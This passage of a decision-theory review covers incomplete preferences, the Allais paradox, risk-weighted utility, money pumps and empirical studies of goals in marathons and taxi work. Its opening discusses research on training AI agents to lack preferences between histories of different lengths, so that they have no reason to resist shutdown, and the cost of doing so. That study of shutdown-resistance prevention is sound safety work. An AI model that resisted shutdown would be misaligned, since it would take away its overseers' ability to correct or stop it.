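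The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit called completeness "actually crazy" as a description of real agents, since working out every comparison would take unlimited resources. Gustafsson partly answers this by treating a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one compares them, so an agent doesn't have to store every ranking, just as a calculator doesn't store every sum. But the agent still needs a method that gives a consistent answer for every pair. David Johnston, also writing under Thornley's post, pointed out that an agent who fills gaps arbitrarily to save effort may create new violations of transitivity, which would make it easier to exploit than before.

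These comments are good reasons not to assume complete preferences by default, but they are not evidence about any actual system. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found completeness reasonable and asked Thornley for a concrete example of a highly capable and useful system without it. Thornley answered that he was working on one.

His later work is about AI systems that do not resist being shut down. The proposal, as Thorstad (2026) describes it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is to train an agent to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers collecting more coins to fewer in ten steps, but has no preference between a ten-step history and a twenty-step one, even if we add a coin to either. It therefore has no reason to prevent a shutdown just to run longer. If capable agents had to complete their preferences to avoid losses, a capable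 agent trained this way would not keep these gaps in its preferences.

In 2026, Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents of this kind in simple grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares and collects coins. Thorstad reports that the agents learned to choose almost evenly between the available lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each. Training can therefore produce the intended behaviour in a small environment, but random choice between lengths is not enough to show that an agent has a gap in its preferences, since an indifferent agent could also choose at random.

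Thorstad objects that the special training reduces performance. Suppose a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it whenever the extra time lets it collect more coins, but the specially trained agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins it could collect. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and doubts that existing arguments about shutdown justify it.

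The agent has no preference for the longer game, so it is no worse off by its own standards and this loss is not a money pump. Its developers have still lost coins, and they may respond by training out this gap in its preferences. Such commercial pressure could remove incomplete preferences even if no agent needed to complete them to protect itself.

Experiments could help settle what capable agents will be like. Researchers could train systems to have known gaps in their preferences, make them more capable, and expose some to exploitative offers and others only to ordinary work. They could then use Thornley's test with the extra dollar to check whether the gaps had survived. If the gaps disappeared only in the systems that faced exploitative offers, that would support the coherence argument. If they disappeared equally in both groups, something other than exploitation would be responsible.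 No such experiment could show whether gaps are irrational, because that depends mainly on whether a rational agent may let options she no longer has affect her choice.

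## Must a rational agent rank gambles by expected utility?

An agent can grade every outcome on one scale and still refuse to rank gambles by their expected utility. The best-known example is the pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised for a 1952 conference in Paris. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, argues that Allais meant to describe what a prudent and rational person might choose, not to expose a common error.

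### The Allais choices

Ahmed's review *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* describes a draw from 100 numbered tickets, where each option pays a prize that depends on the ticket drawn.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option 2 | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option 3 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
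| Option 4 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

An agent first chooses between Options 1 and 2. Option 1 is $1 million for sure, while Option 2 gives a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. She then chooses between Option 3, an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and Option 4, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million.

Many people choose Options 1 and 4. They don't want to risk a sure million, but when they will probably win nothing anyway, they accept a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize.

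No utility function fits this pattern if the agent maximises expected utility. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring Option 1 to Option 2 means that

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring Option 4 to Option 3 means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0).

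Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1),

which contradicts the earlier result. It doesn't help to suppose that the extra $4 million adds little utility, because the contradiction holds for any three numbers.

The pattern breaks the independence axiom. Let L be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Option 2 is then an 11 per cent chance of L and an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, and Option 1 has $1 million in place of L. Option 4 is an 11 per cent chance of L and an 89 per cent chance of nothing, and Option 3 again has $1 million in place of L. By independence, both choices should follow the agent's preference between $1 million and L, so she should choose either Options 1 and 3 or Options 2 and 4.

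### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

*Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of the same name, lists three responses to the Allais choices. We can reject expected utility, call the choices irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the choices fit expected utility. Buchak rejects expected utility, and her alternative is probably its strongest rival as an account of rational choice. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), she holds that a rational decision depends on the agent's attitude to risk as well as the agent's utilities and probabilities.

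The theory is easier to understand if we calculate expected utility in an unusual way, starting with the utility of the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement in utility multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose getting nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2. Option 2 offers a 99 per cent chance of at least $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, so its expected utility is 0 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 1.09.

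Buchak's agent first adjusts each of these chances with a risk function r, which rises from 0 for an impossible improvement to 1 for a certain one. For outcomes x₁, x₂ and x₃, ordered from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x₁) + r(chance of at least x₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(chance of x₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)].

If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter as much as a certain one. The four options then have these scores:

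| | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| Option 3 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| Option 4 | 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.0200 |

This agent chooses Options 1 and 4. As *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains, r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility, and a function such as the square root of p describes someone who seeks risk.

Like expected utility theory, Buchak's theory assigns every gamble a single number, so the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Under expected utility, someone who refuses a gamble with a higher average payout must get less utility from each extra dollar than from the one before. Buchak (2012) objects in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that this leaves no room for caring about features of a whole gamble, such as its worst possible result. In her theory, a person can value every dollar equally and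 still dislike risk.

The courier could not reason in the same way under this theory. Suppose r(p) = p², on-time delivery has utility 1, late delivery 0.36 and a lost parcel 0. A guaranteed late delivery scores 0.36, and an even chance of on-time delivery or loss scores 0.25, so the courier prefers the late delivery. But that preference no longer settles the choice between the two plans, because the 90 per cent chance of on-time delivery that they share does not cancel out. Plan A scores 0.36 + 0.81 × 0.64 = 0.8784 and Plan B scores 0.95² = 0.9025, so the courier chooses Plan B, even though it might lose the parcel.

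A more serious difficulty is that a sum of money is only part of an outcome. How good it is to have $1 million depends on how the rest of one's life goes, so even Option 1 is a gamble. Suppose the rest of the agent's life is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of utility, whichever prize the agent wins. This makes no difference to the options' expected utilities. But with r(p) = p², Option 1 now scores 0.50 and Option 2 scores 0.54, while Option 4 still beats Option 3. The agent therefore takes the risk both times and no longer shows the Allais pattern.

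We can restore it by lowering the utility of $5 million from 2 to 1.2. The theory can therefore still fit the choices, but how it explains them depends on how much of the agent's life we include in the outcomes.

### The sure-thing principle

Savage's sure-thing principle requires the agent to ignore tickets 12–100, because their prize is the same under Option 1 as under Option 2, and the same under Option 3 as under Option 4. If we cover their column in the table, Option 1 looks the same as Option 3, and Option 2 looks the same as Option 4. An agent who chooses Option 1 over Option 2 and Option 4 over Option 3 is therefore letting her choices depend on tickets whose prizes those choices don't affect.

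Savage himself made the Allais choices when Allais first gave him the problem. After working through a table like this one, he reversed his preference between Options 3 and 4 and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

A defender of the Allais choices can agree that what tickets 12–100 pay doesn't affect what the agent gains or loses by choosing one option over the other, but still hold that it affects what kind of gamble she faces. If those tickets pay $1 million, Option 1 is free of risk, whereas if they pay nothing, neither option is close to risk-free. The sure-thing principle assumes that a rational agent must not care about this difference, which is the point in dispute.

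Mongin concludes that giving extra weight to certainty is neither rational nor irrational if rationality means only consistent choice. This conclusion rebuts the charge that the Allais choices are obviously confused, but it is not a reason to make them.

### A money pump for independence

Gustafsson's money pump is meant to show what is wrong with these preferences without assuming the sure-thing principle. It works against the risk-weighted agent whose scores are in the table. She prefers L to $1 million, because L scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, while $1 million scores 1. But she prefers Option 1 to Option 2, which replaces the $1 million with L on tickets 1–11.

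Suppose she has $1 million and an exploiter tells her in advance what he will do:

1. He offers to go away if she pays him $1,000.
2. If she refuses, he draws a ticket. She keeps her million if it is one of tickets 12–100.
3. If it is one of tickets 1–11, he offers her L in exchange for the million.

She knows she would gladly accept L if the exploiter offered it, so refusing to pay amounts to choosing Option 2. Assuming that losing $1,000 hardly changes her utility, she prefers a certain $999,000 to Option 2, so she pays. She could have kept the whole million by refusing both offers.

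Someone who prefers $1 million to L can be exploited in the same way if she starts with Option 4. Gustafsson also has a money pump that works whatever the agent thinks of L. A coin toss gives her either Option 2 or Option 3. Afterwards, she would pay a little to exchange Option 2 for Option 1, or Option 3 for Option 4. But she has a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing whether the toss is between Options 2 and 3 or between Options 1 and 4. Before the toss, she can see that the exchanges would cost money without improving her chances, so she pays a smaller fee to prevent them, even though she could have kept whatever the coin gave her for free.

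Neither pump assumes complete preferences, so an agent can't escape them by pointing to gaps in hers. To establish the full independence axiom, *Money-Pump Arguments* also relies on completeness, transitivity and a principle against choosing a gamble that is worse at every level of risk.

### Sticking to a plan

The agent could resolve at the start to refuse both offers, and then do so. This is resolute choice, and it would leave her with the full million. But if the exploiter draws one of tickets 1–11, she will prefer L to the million. Gustafsson considers several accounts of what would hold her to the plan and rejects them all:

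- She might act against her preference. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, since her preference already takes account of everything she cares about.
- She might change her preferences when she adopts the plan. In that case, he says, the original preferences were at fault.
- She might make herself unable to accept L. This is an extra option that the original problem did not include, and the exploiter could charge her more for it than for going away.
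- She might care about keeping to her plans. Gustafsson replies that having once made a plan is no reason to follow it after the reasons for it have gone.

His case is stronger here than it was against Thornley's rule for agents with incomplete preferences, because the resolute Allais chooser has to turn down an option she strictly prefers.

She could instead accept that she will pay. Before the draw, she is certain to get a million unless she later trades it away, and she knows she will trade it away if one of tickets 1–11 is drawn. For $1,000 she buys the certainty she would otherwise lose by trading. Gustafsson would reply, as he did about the dean's candidate, that she needs to buy it only because of her own preferences.

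That is true, but it counts against her only if a rational agent must want the same thing before and after the draw rules out tickets 12–100. Someone who rejects independence has already denied this. The pump therefore shows that an agent with Allais preferences can lose money if she cannot commit to a plan in advance, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks the distribution of outcomes across the whole gamble matters.

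### Putting regret into the outcomes

A defender of expected utility can also accept the Allais choices and redescribe the outcomes. If the agent draws ticket 1 under Option 2, she wins nothing after turning down a sure million, and may bitterly regret it. Under Option 4, she was always likely to win nothing. "Nothing, after turning down a sure million" could then be a worse outcome than "nothing", so u(0) would no longer stand for the same outcome in both choices and the contradiction would disappear.

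We can work out how strong the regret must be. Let nothing have utility 0 and $1 million utility 1, and let regret subtract d from the utility of nothing. The agent prefers Option 1 to Option 2 if

1 > 0.10u(5) + 0.89 − 0.01d,

which means that d must be greater than 10u(5) − 11. If $5 million has utility 1.2, regret has to be worse than losing $1 million. If $5 million has utility 2, it has to be more than nine times as bad. Redescription therefore has some content, as long as we have an independent idea of how much regret the agent would feel.

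Without such limits, any preferences could be made to fit the theory by redescribing the outcomes, as with Maurice's holidays. Broome's test allows the new outcome only if it can be rational to prefer plain "nothing" to "nothing, after turning down a sure million". A strict reader might dismiss regret, as Gustafsson dismissed the candidate's dislike of having paid needlessly, but others will find it reasonable to want to avoid a painful feeling.

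But regret may not be the agent's reason. Suppose she knows she will forget the choice as soon as she makes it. If she still takes the sure million, redescribing the outcomes requires some other difference between the two ways of winning nothing, and it is hard to think of one that does not simply restate her dislike of the gamble.

The choices can also fit a binary goal that changes with the offer. LiCalzi (1998), in *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty*, explains the Allais paradox by letting the agent's uncertain target depend on context. For example, when she is offered a sure $1 million, her target might be $1 million, which Option 1 meets for certain and Option 2 meets with probability 0.99. Without that offer, her target might be equally likely to be $1 million or $5 million. Option 3 would then meet it with probability 0.055 and Option 4 with probability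 0.10. This plausibly explains why people choose as they do, but it leaves open whether a rational agent's target should change this way.

### Do people change their choices when they understand the axiom?

If the Allais choices are mistakes like the one Savage thought he had made, people should correct them once they understand the independence axiom. Experiments can test this, and the results matter to anyone who defends the axiom by saying that reasonable people accept it on reflection. But the results cannot settle whether rationality requires the axiom, because people can be wrong about which rules to accept.

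In an early experiment that Mongin describes, MacCrimmon (1968) gave business people written arguments for both sides and then interviewed them. The participants moved towards the axiom, but the interviewer may have talked them into it. Slovic and Tversky (1974) therefore dropped the interview and had 29 participants make the Allais choices, read an argument and choose again. In the second round, 17 showed the Allais pattern.

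The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical. Slovic and Tversky also got a conflicting result from a separate group, who rated the arguments before making any choices. This group tended to favour Allais's reasoning but mostly chose in line with expected utility.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that a later repetition with real payments supported the original finding. Each of the 147 participants read an argument against their own choices. About 41 per cent broke the sure-thing principle both before and after reading. But both arguments evidently persuaded people, since 32 of the 60 who had broken the principle switched to obeying it, and 31 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to the Allais pattern.

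Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied 110 participants, mostly students. They first showed participants general rules, using coloured circles to stand for lotteries, and asked whether they wanted each rule to choose for them. The participants then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Finally, they saw any conflicts between their choices and the rules they had selected, and could change either, both or neither. All three stages could affect what they earned.

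Independence was selected as a rule by 83 per cent of participants, but 75 per cent of those people went on to break it. To check that participants were not just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered them an opposite rule, which reversed the preference that independence requires. They later repeated this part of the experiment online with 500 people. The table shows what people did about each conflict with a rule they had selected.

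| Rule and setting | Conflicts | Changed lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite rule, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people were about twice as likely to change their lottery choices as to drop independence. This may support Savage less than it seems to, because online participants revised their choices just as often to fit the opposite rule, which there is no good reason to follow. Many of them may have been deferring to a rule or answering carelessly rather than correcting a mistake. Those with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped independence, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often.

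Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. They found good evidence that people regard violations of transitivity as mistakes, but no good evidence that they regard violations of independence as mistakes. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of more complex axioms even when someone points them out, so the result does not show that participants understood independence and rejected it.

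How the experimenter presents the problem also seems to matter. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, confronted participants with their own inconsistent answers to hypothetical questions about risk. When participants saw simple and compound versions of the same choice side by side, they tended to revise their answers to fit independence.

Herweg and colleagues instead displayed the lotteries so that participants could see what each would have paid on the same draw, which makes possible regret easy to notice. They left out the implausible opposite rules and let people revise all their choices, not only those that broke a rule. One of their four rules was branch independence, which the Allais pattern breaks. Under this rule, changing a prize that two lotteries share must not change the choice between them.

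They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting and obeying the rule, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Across the four rules, nearly 70 per cent of the violations they could classify were intentional. For branch independence too, more people broke the rule intentionally than by mistake. This is the best evidence so far that many people stand by such choices after seeing the rule and their own violations together, although someone who had misunderstood the rule could have given the same answers.

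## How people behave when they have a goal to reach

We can learn about people's preferences from their choices between gambles, and also from how hard they work towards a goal and whether they ease off once they reach it. Suppose a runner hopes to finish a marathon in four hours. If she treats the goal as a cut-off, finishing in 4:01 is no better to her than finishing in 4:30. If she only prefers faster times, four hours has no special importance. Or she might always prefer a faster time but care most about reaching the goal.

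The table illustrates these possibilities with made-up utilities. A bend changes how much each extra minute is worth, while a jump adds a bonus for reaching the goal.

| Finishing time | Two-valued | Smooth | Bend at the goal | Jump at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:02 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| 4:01 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 4:00 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3:59 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3:58 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

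Suppose each minute she gains adds 1.5 units of discomfort. With the smooth function she wouldn't speed up, because a minute is worth only 1. With the bend, each minute is worth 2 until she reaches four hours and 1 afterwards, so she speeds up to four hours and no further. The jump has the same effect, but only if the goal is close enough. From 4:05, reaching it would bring 8 units of value for 7.5 of discomfort, so she would speed up. From 4:07, it would bring 10 for 10.5, so she wouldn't. With the two-valued function she would give up at 4:03, and after that she would have no reason to run.

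### Goals as reference points

Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999), in *Goals as Reference Points*, proposed that goals affect people as prospect theory describes. Prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Losses matter more than gains of the same size (loss aversion), and each further step away from the reference point matters less than the one before (diminishing sensitivity).

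The textbook chapter *Reference dependence* reproduces one of their scenarios. Sally and Trish usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally sets a goal of 31 and Trish a goal of 39, and both stop, very tired, after 35. If goals are reference points, Sally should be pleased and Trish disappointed.

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to people's choices between gambles. It raises the distance from the reference point to the power 0.88 and multiplies losses by 2.25. By this formula, the 35 sit-ups are worth about 3.4 to Sally and −7.6 to Trish. A smooth function of the number of sit-ups would give both women the same value. But a two-valued function also makes Sally a success and Trish a failure, so we cannot tell from their feelings whether the value function has a cut-off or a bend at the goal.

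By the same formula, one more sit-up at 35 is worth 1.7 to Trish but only 0.7 to Sally. At 38, when one more would complete Trish's goal, it is worth 2.25 to her. Trish should therefore try harder than Sally, and hardest just before she reaches 39. With a two-valued function, a sit-up that left Trish short of 39 would be worth nothing in itself.

*Round Numbers as Goals* (Pope and Simonsohn, 2011) looked for this extra effort. In hypothetical scenarios, people reported a stronger desire to try harder when just short of a round number. Professional baseball players tended to end the season with a batting average just above .300 rather than just below it, and students were more likely to retake the SAT, an American college admissions test, if their score was just below a round number. *Personal Bests as Reference Points* (Anderson and Green, 2018) found a similar pattern when people were just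 short of their own records, and less motivation after they had set new ones.

However, batting averages and test scores can affect pay and college admission, so even a rational person with no special feeling about round numbers might try to reach them. Amateur marathons are a better test because few runners win anything.

### Finishing just under a round time

Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, analysed 9,524,071 marathon finishing times, mostly from the United States. The published version has 9,789,093, but the figures here come from the earlier version.

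Round times are plausible goals for marathon runners. Allen and colleagues cite a survey at 15 marathons in which 86 per cent of runners had a time goal. About half of those goals were multiples of 30 minutes, and 70 per cent were multiples of 10 minutes. If such goals affect effort, unusually many runners should finish just under round times.

| Round time | How many more runners finished in the minute before than in the minute after |
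|---|---|
| 3:00 | 51.4% |
| 3:10 | 12.1% |
| 3:20 | 8.6% |
| 3:30 | 21.7% |
| 3:40 | 9.6% |
| 3:50 | 7.2% |
| 4:00 | 29.6% |

All these times are faster than the median, where the number of finishers generally rises from one minute to the next. If runners made no special effort to beat the round times, we would expect slightly fewer of them to finish in the minute before each one than in the minute after.

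Allen and colleagues estimated how many extra runners finished just before each round time. They fitted a smooth curve to the finishing times on either side of the mark and compared the curve with the actual number of finishers in the four minutes before the mark. There were 24.6 per cent more finishers than expected just before three hours, and about 47,000 more than expected just before four hours.

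Some of this comes from planning. Even after 10 kilometres, slightly more runners than expected were on pace to finish just under three hours. The rest comes from effort near the end. Allen and colleagues measured this in 868,039 races with times recorded along the course. Most runners slow down over the last 2.195 kilometres. Those on pace for about four hours slowed by 6 to 8 per cent, while those on pace to finish 5 to 15 minutes earlier or later slowed by 8 to 11 per cent. About a quarter of all runners sped up, compared with about 35 per cent of those on target for a round time.

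Allen and colleagues considered several other explanations:

- **Qualifying for the Boston Marathon.** Boston admits most runners only if they have run another marathon fast enough, and its standards are round times. But three hours has not been one of them since 1989. Leaving out runners for whom a round time was a qualifying time made little difference to most of the results.
- **Pace setters.** Large marathons provide runners who keep to a planned time for others to follow. Runners who follow the same one should cross the line together, but Chicago runners whose own times were just under four hours crossed it at widely different moments, because they had started at different moments. Finishing times also cluster in marathons with fewer than 200 finishers, which almost certainly had no official pace setters.
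- **Other runners nearby.** In those small races, the average gap between one finisher and the next was more than two and a half minutes, so few runners had anyone to keep up with.
- **Attention to the first digits.** If people simply noticed the change from 3:29 to 3:30, they should notice the change from 3:19 to 3:20 just as much. The effect at 3:30 is more than twice as large.

Allen and colleagues could not rule out that runners want to impress other people. If so, the round time still matters, but perhaps because the runners' friends care about it rather than because the runners do.

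### A cut-off, a bend or a jump?

A smooth function does not fit the marathon results, because runners whose abilities vary smoothly would have smoothly varying finishing times. A single two-valued goal does not fit well either, because runners on pace to miss four hours by ten minutes kept trying, though they slowed down somewhat more than others.

A defender of cut-offs could reply that these runners had switched to an easier goal, and there is good evidence that some do. Among runners who were on pace at halfway to finish in 3:45 or less but then slowed badly, unusually many still finished just under four hours. In Chicago in 2007, when the temperature approached 32 °C and nearly everyone slowed down, finishing times still clustered below 4:00, 4:30 and 5:00. But a runner who prefers 3:30 to 4:00 and 4:00 to 4:30 has more than two levels of success. If her utility function has enough steps,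 it is hard to tell from a graded function with several jumps.

It is harder to tell whether runners' satisfaction bends at the goal, as loss aversion implies, or jumps there, as a bonus for reaching it implies. Allen and colleagues simulated runners of both kinds, and each produced a cluster of finishing times similar to the real one. The main difference is that a bonus motivates only runners who can reach the goal, while loss aversion gives everyone short of it a reason to go faster. Marathoners' own reports suggest that both effects are present. In a survey by Markle and colleagues, which Allen and colleagues cite, satisfaction jumped at the goal, fell more steeply below it than it rose above it, and changed less with each additional minute from the goal.

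The simulations don't show how many runners think this way, because a few runners with a strong attachment to a round time can produce the same cluster of finishing times as many with a weak one. In the simulation that best matched the times around four hours, only 6 per cent of runners had a reference point there.

The evidence for the clustering is also stronger than the evidence that loss aversion explains it. Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018) note in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* that people are sometimes more sensitive to positive outcomes than to negative ones and may use several reference points at once. For example, a runner might compare her time with both her original goal and an easier one.

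### Do taxi drivers stop at a daily target?

The economist Colin Camerer and colleagues argued in 1997 that New York taxi drivers set a daily income target and go home when they reach it. Drivers who lease a cab for a shift pay a fixed fee, keep the fares and can stop whenever they like. Farber (2014) recounts in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* that Camerer and colleagues compared the hours drivers worked each day with their average hourly earnings that day, and found that drivers worked less on days when they earned more per hour.

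Economists measure this response by the wage elasticity of hours, the percentage change in hours for each 1 per cent rise in hourly earnings. A driver who always stops after earning $240 works 10 hours at $24 an hour and 8 hours at $30, an elasticity of −1. Standard theory predicts a positive elasticity for temporary changes in pay, since it makes sense to work longer when hourly pay is higher.

A bend at the target predicts more complicated behavior. The table applies Farber's version of the model to a driver with a target of $240. It assumes that each hour is more tiring than the last and, for the bend, that a dollar below the target is worth twice as much as one above it.

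| Earnings per hour | Hours with a two-valued function | Hours with a smooth function | Hours with a bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 12.0 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| $24 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| $34 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 7.1 |
| $38 | 6.3 | 11.9 | 7.9 |

When pay is between about $24 and $34 an hour, the driver whose utility function bends at the target stops exactly there, like the driver with a two-valued function. She stops short of the target when pay is below this range and goes past it when pay is above. Outside the range, she works longer as pay rises. A positive elasticity of hours with respect to pay over all days therefore counts against a strict target but does not rule out a bend.

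The target may also change from day to day. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that people use their expectations as their reference point. A driver who expects a busy Friday would then aim for more money and work longer, as standard theory predicts. She would behave like a target earner only when her earnings surprised her, and Farber estimated that surprises account for just an eighth of the variation in hourly earnings.

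Farber analysed about five million shifts by 8,802 drivers, using electronic records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more per hour, even when the increase was unexpected. The elasticity of hours worked with respect to hourly earnings varied between drivers but was rarely far below zero. New drivers with lower elasticities were more likely to leave the trade, and the elasticities of those who stayed rose with experience.

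Farber also tested the popular idea that taxis are scarce in the rain because drivers reach their targets early. There were about 7 per cent fewer taxis in rainy hours, but drivers earned no more per hour than usual, because passengers were easier to find but traffic was slower. Drivers therefore could not have been reaching their targets sooner, and Farber concluded that some stopped because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

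### Why the taxi studies disagreed

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers calculate hourly earnings. Suppose a driver earns $240 in 8 hours, or $30 an hour, but the record wrongly shows 10 hours. The calculated wage falls to $24, and the driver appears to have worked longer for lower pay. Camerer and colleagues tried to avoid this by using other drivers' earnings on the same day. That removes the recording error, but not the effect of conditions that change both earnings and every driver's willingness to work.

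Farber's earlier studies instead asked what makes a driver stop after a particular trip. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), he argued that one good day hardly changes a person's wealth, so the hours a driver has worked should affect the decision to stop much more than the money earned. He found no statistically significant effect of income, but his sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. His 2008 study, *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, allowed for a daily income target. He found some evidence of a target, but it varied greatly from day to day, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it.

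Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, used the same approach with more than 170 million trips from 2013, and also examined when in the shift drivers had earned their money. They compared drivers who had worked for about the same time, allowing for their usual habits, the time of day, the location, the weather and the minutes they had spent with passengers. After eight and a half hours, a driver had about a 13 per cent chance of stopping after any given trip. If the driver had earned 10 per cent more so far, that chance was 3 per cent higher in relative terms, or between 13 and 14 per cent.

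Extra money had a much larger effect when it came later. In the eighth hour, it raised the chance of stopping by about 10 per cent in relative terms. In the fifth hour, it raised the chance by less than 4 per cent, and in the first four hours it had little or no effect.

A fixed daily target cannot explain this, because a dollar from the first hour brings the driver as close to the target as a dollar from the eighth. A smooth function doesn't explain it either, because a good hour tends to predict another good one, which is a reason to continue. Thakral and Tô propose that the function has a bend at a reference point that moves. When drivers earn more than they expected, they at first feel ahead and are more willing to stop, but they soon get used to the extra money. By their estimate, the reference point moves by about 40 per cent of a surprise within an hour and 90 per cent within four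 hours. After a windfall of $20, a driver would still feel about $12 ahead an hour later, but only $2 ahead after four hours.

This explains much of the earlier disagreement. Studies of total daily income combined recent earnings, which affect stopping, with earlier earnings, which mostly do not, so they found weak or inconsistent effects. A researcher who assumed the reference point was fixed would also mistake its movement during the shift for an unstable target. The explanation holds only if, after all these adjustments, drivers who have just earned more are not also more tired.

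*Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* uses a different source of surprises, bookings in Singapore that passengers cancelled or missed. These are largely a matter of luck, so they are less likely than a busy evening to reflect conditions that affect all drivers. The study found that drivers' responses, and how those responses varied with the drivers' earnings, fitted income targeting.

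A reference point that follows recent earnings is closer to an expectation than to a goal. In *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, Dupas and Robinson studied 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in Kenya and found something more like a deliberate goal: many drivers treated the cash they needed that day as a target. Dupas and Robinson suggest that drivers adopt this rule to stop themselves from quitting too early, because the work is exhausting. If so, a driver can follow a binary rule and still prefer more money to less.

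## Do actual choices fit any utility function?

The studies of runners and taxi drivers examined the shape of people's utility functions and assumed that each person has one. Economists can test this assumption by recording many choices by the same person and looking for contradictions. The weakest requirement is that some utility function, of any shape, fits all the choices, and fitting expected utility is a much stronger requirement.

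### What two choices can reveal

Revealed preference tests start from the inference that if someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle cost less, she strictly prefers the first.

Suppose a fair coin will decide whether a person's heads tokens or her tails tokens pay out. She has 60 points to spend on tokens and can't save any. In the first round a heads token costs 1 point and a tails token costs 2, and in the second round the prices swap.

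| Bundle | Cost in the first round | Cost in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: 10 heads, 25 tails | 60 | 45 |
| Second choice: 22 heads, 16 tails | 54 | 60 |

In the first round, she could have bought her second bundle for 54 points and had 6 left for more tokens, so she seems to prefer the first bundle. In the second round, she could have bought the first bundle for 45 points, so she seems to prefer the second. No utility function can fit both choices, because it would have to give each bundle a higher number than the other.

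Economists measure how serious a contradiction is with Sydney Afriat's efficiency index. We cut every budget by the same proportion and count a bundle as rejected only if it fits within the reduced budget. Once both budgets fall below 54 points, the second bundle no longer fits the first round's budget and the contradiction disappears. Her score is therefore 54/60, or 0.90, which means that inconsistency may have wasted up to 10 per cent of her budget. A person with no contradictions scores 1.

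Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) point out in *Who Is (More) Rational?* that inconsistent choices also expose a person to a money pump. A trader who could buy at either round's prices could get the first bundle for 45 points and sell it to her for 60, then get the second for 54 and sell it to her for 60, for a total gain of 21 points.

Contradictions can also involve chains of three or more bundles. Afriat proved in 1967 that if a person's choices from budgets like these contain no contradiction of any length, some continuous utility function that rises with the number of tokens fits all the choices.

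A stricter test also requires people to respect the probabilities. Since the coin is fair, 25 heads and 10 tails offers the same gamble as 10 heads and 25 tails, but in the first round it would have cost 45 points instead of 60. She could have bought the same gamble and spent the other 15 points on extra tokens, which is better whatever her attitude to risk. Her choice therefore violates what economists call stochastic dominance. If the utility function must also respect dominance, her score falls from 0.90 to 45/60, or 0.75. Requiring expected utility as well doesn't lower it further in this example.

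### Fifty portfolios

In *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014) asked 154 people to divide a budget between three accounts, only one of which would pay out. One account had a known chance of one in three. The other two had unknown chances that added up to two thirds. Each person made 50 choices at randomly varied prices and received the payout from one of those choices.

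Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, tested these choices against four demands, each stronger than the last.

| What the choices must fit | Perfect scores | Scores above 0.9 | Scores above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some utility function | 20 people | Over 75% | Over 50% |
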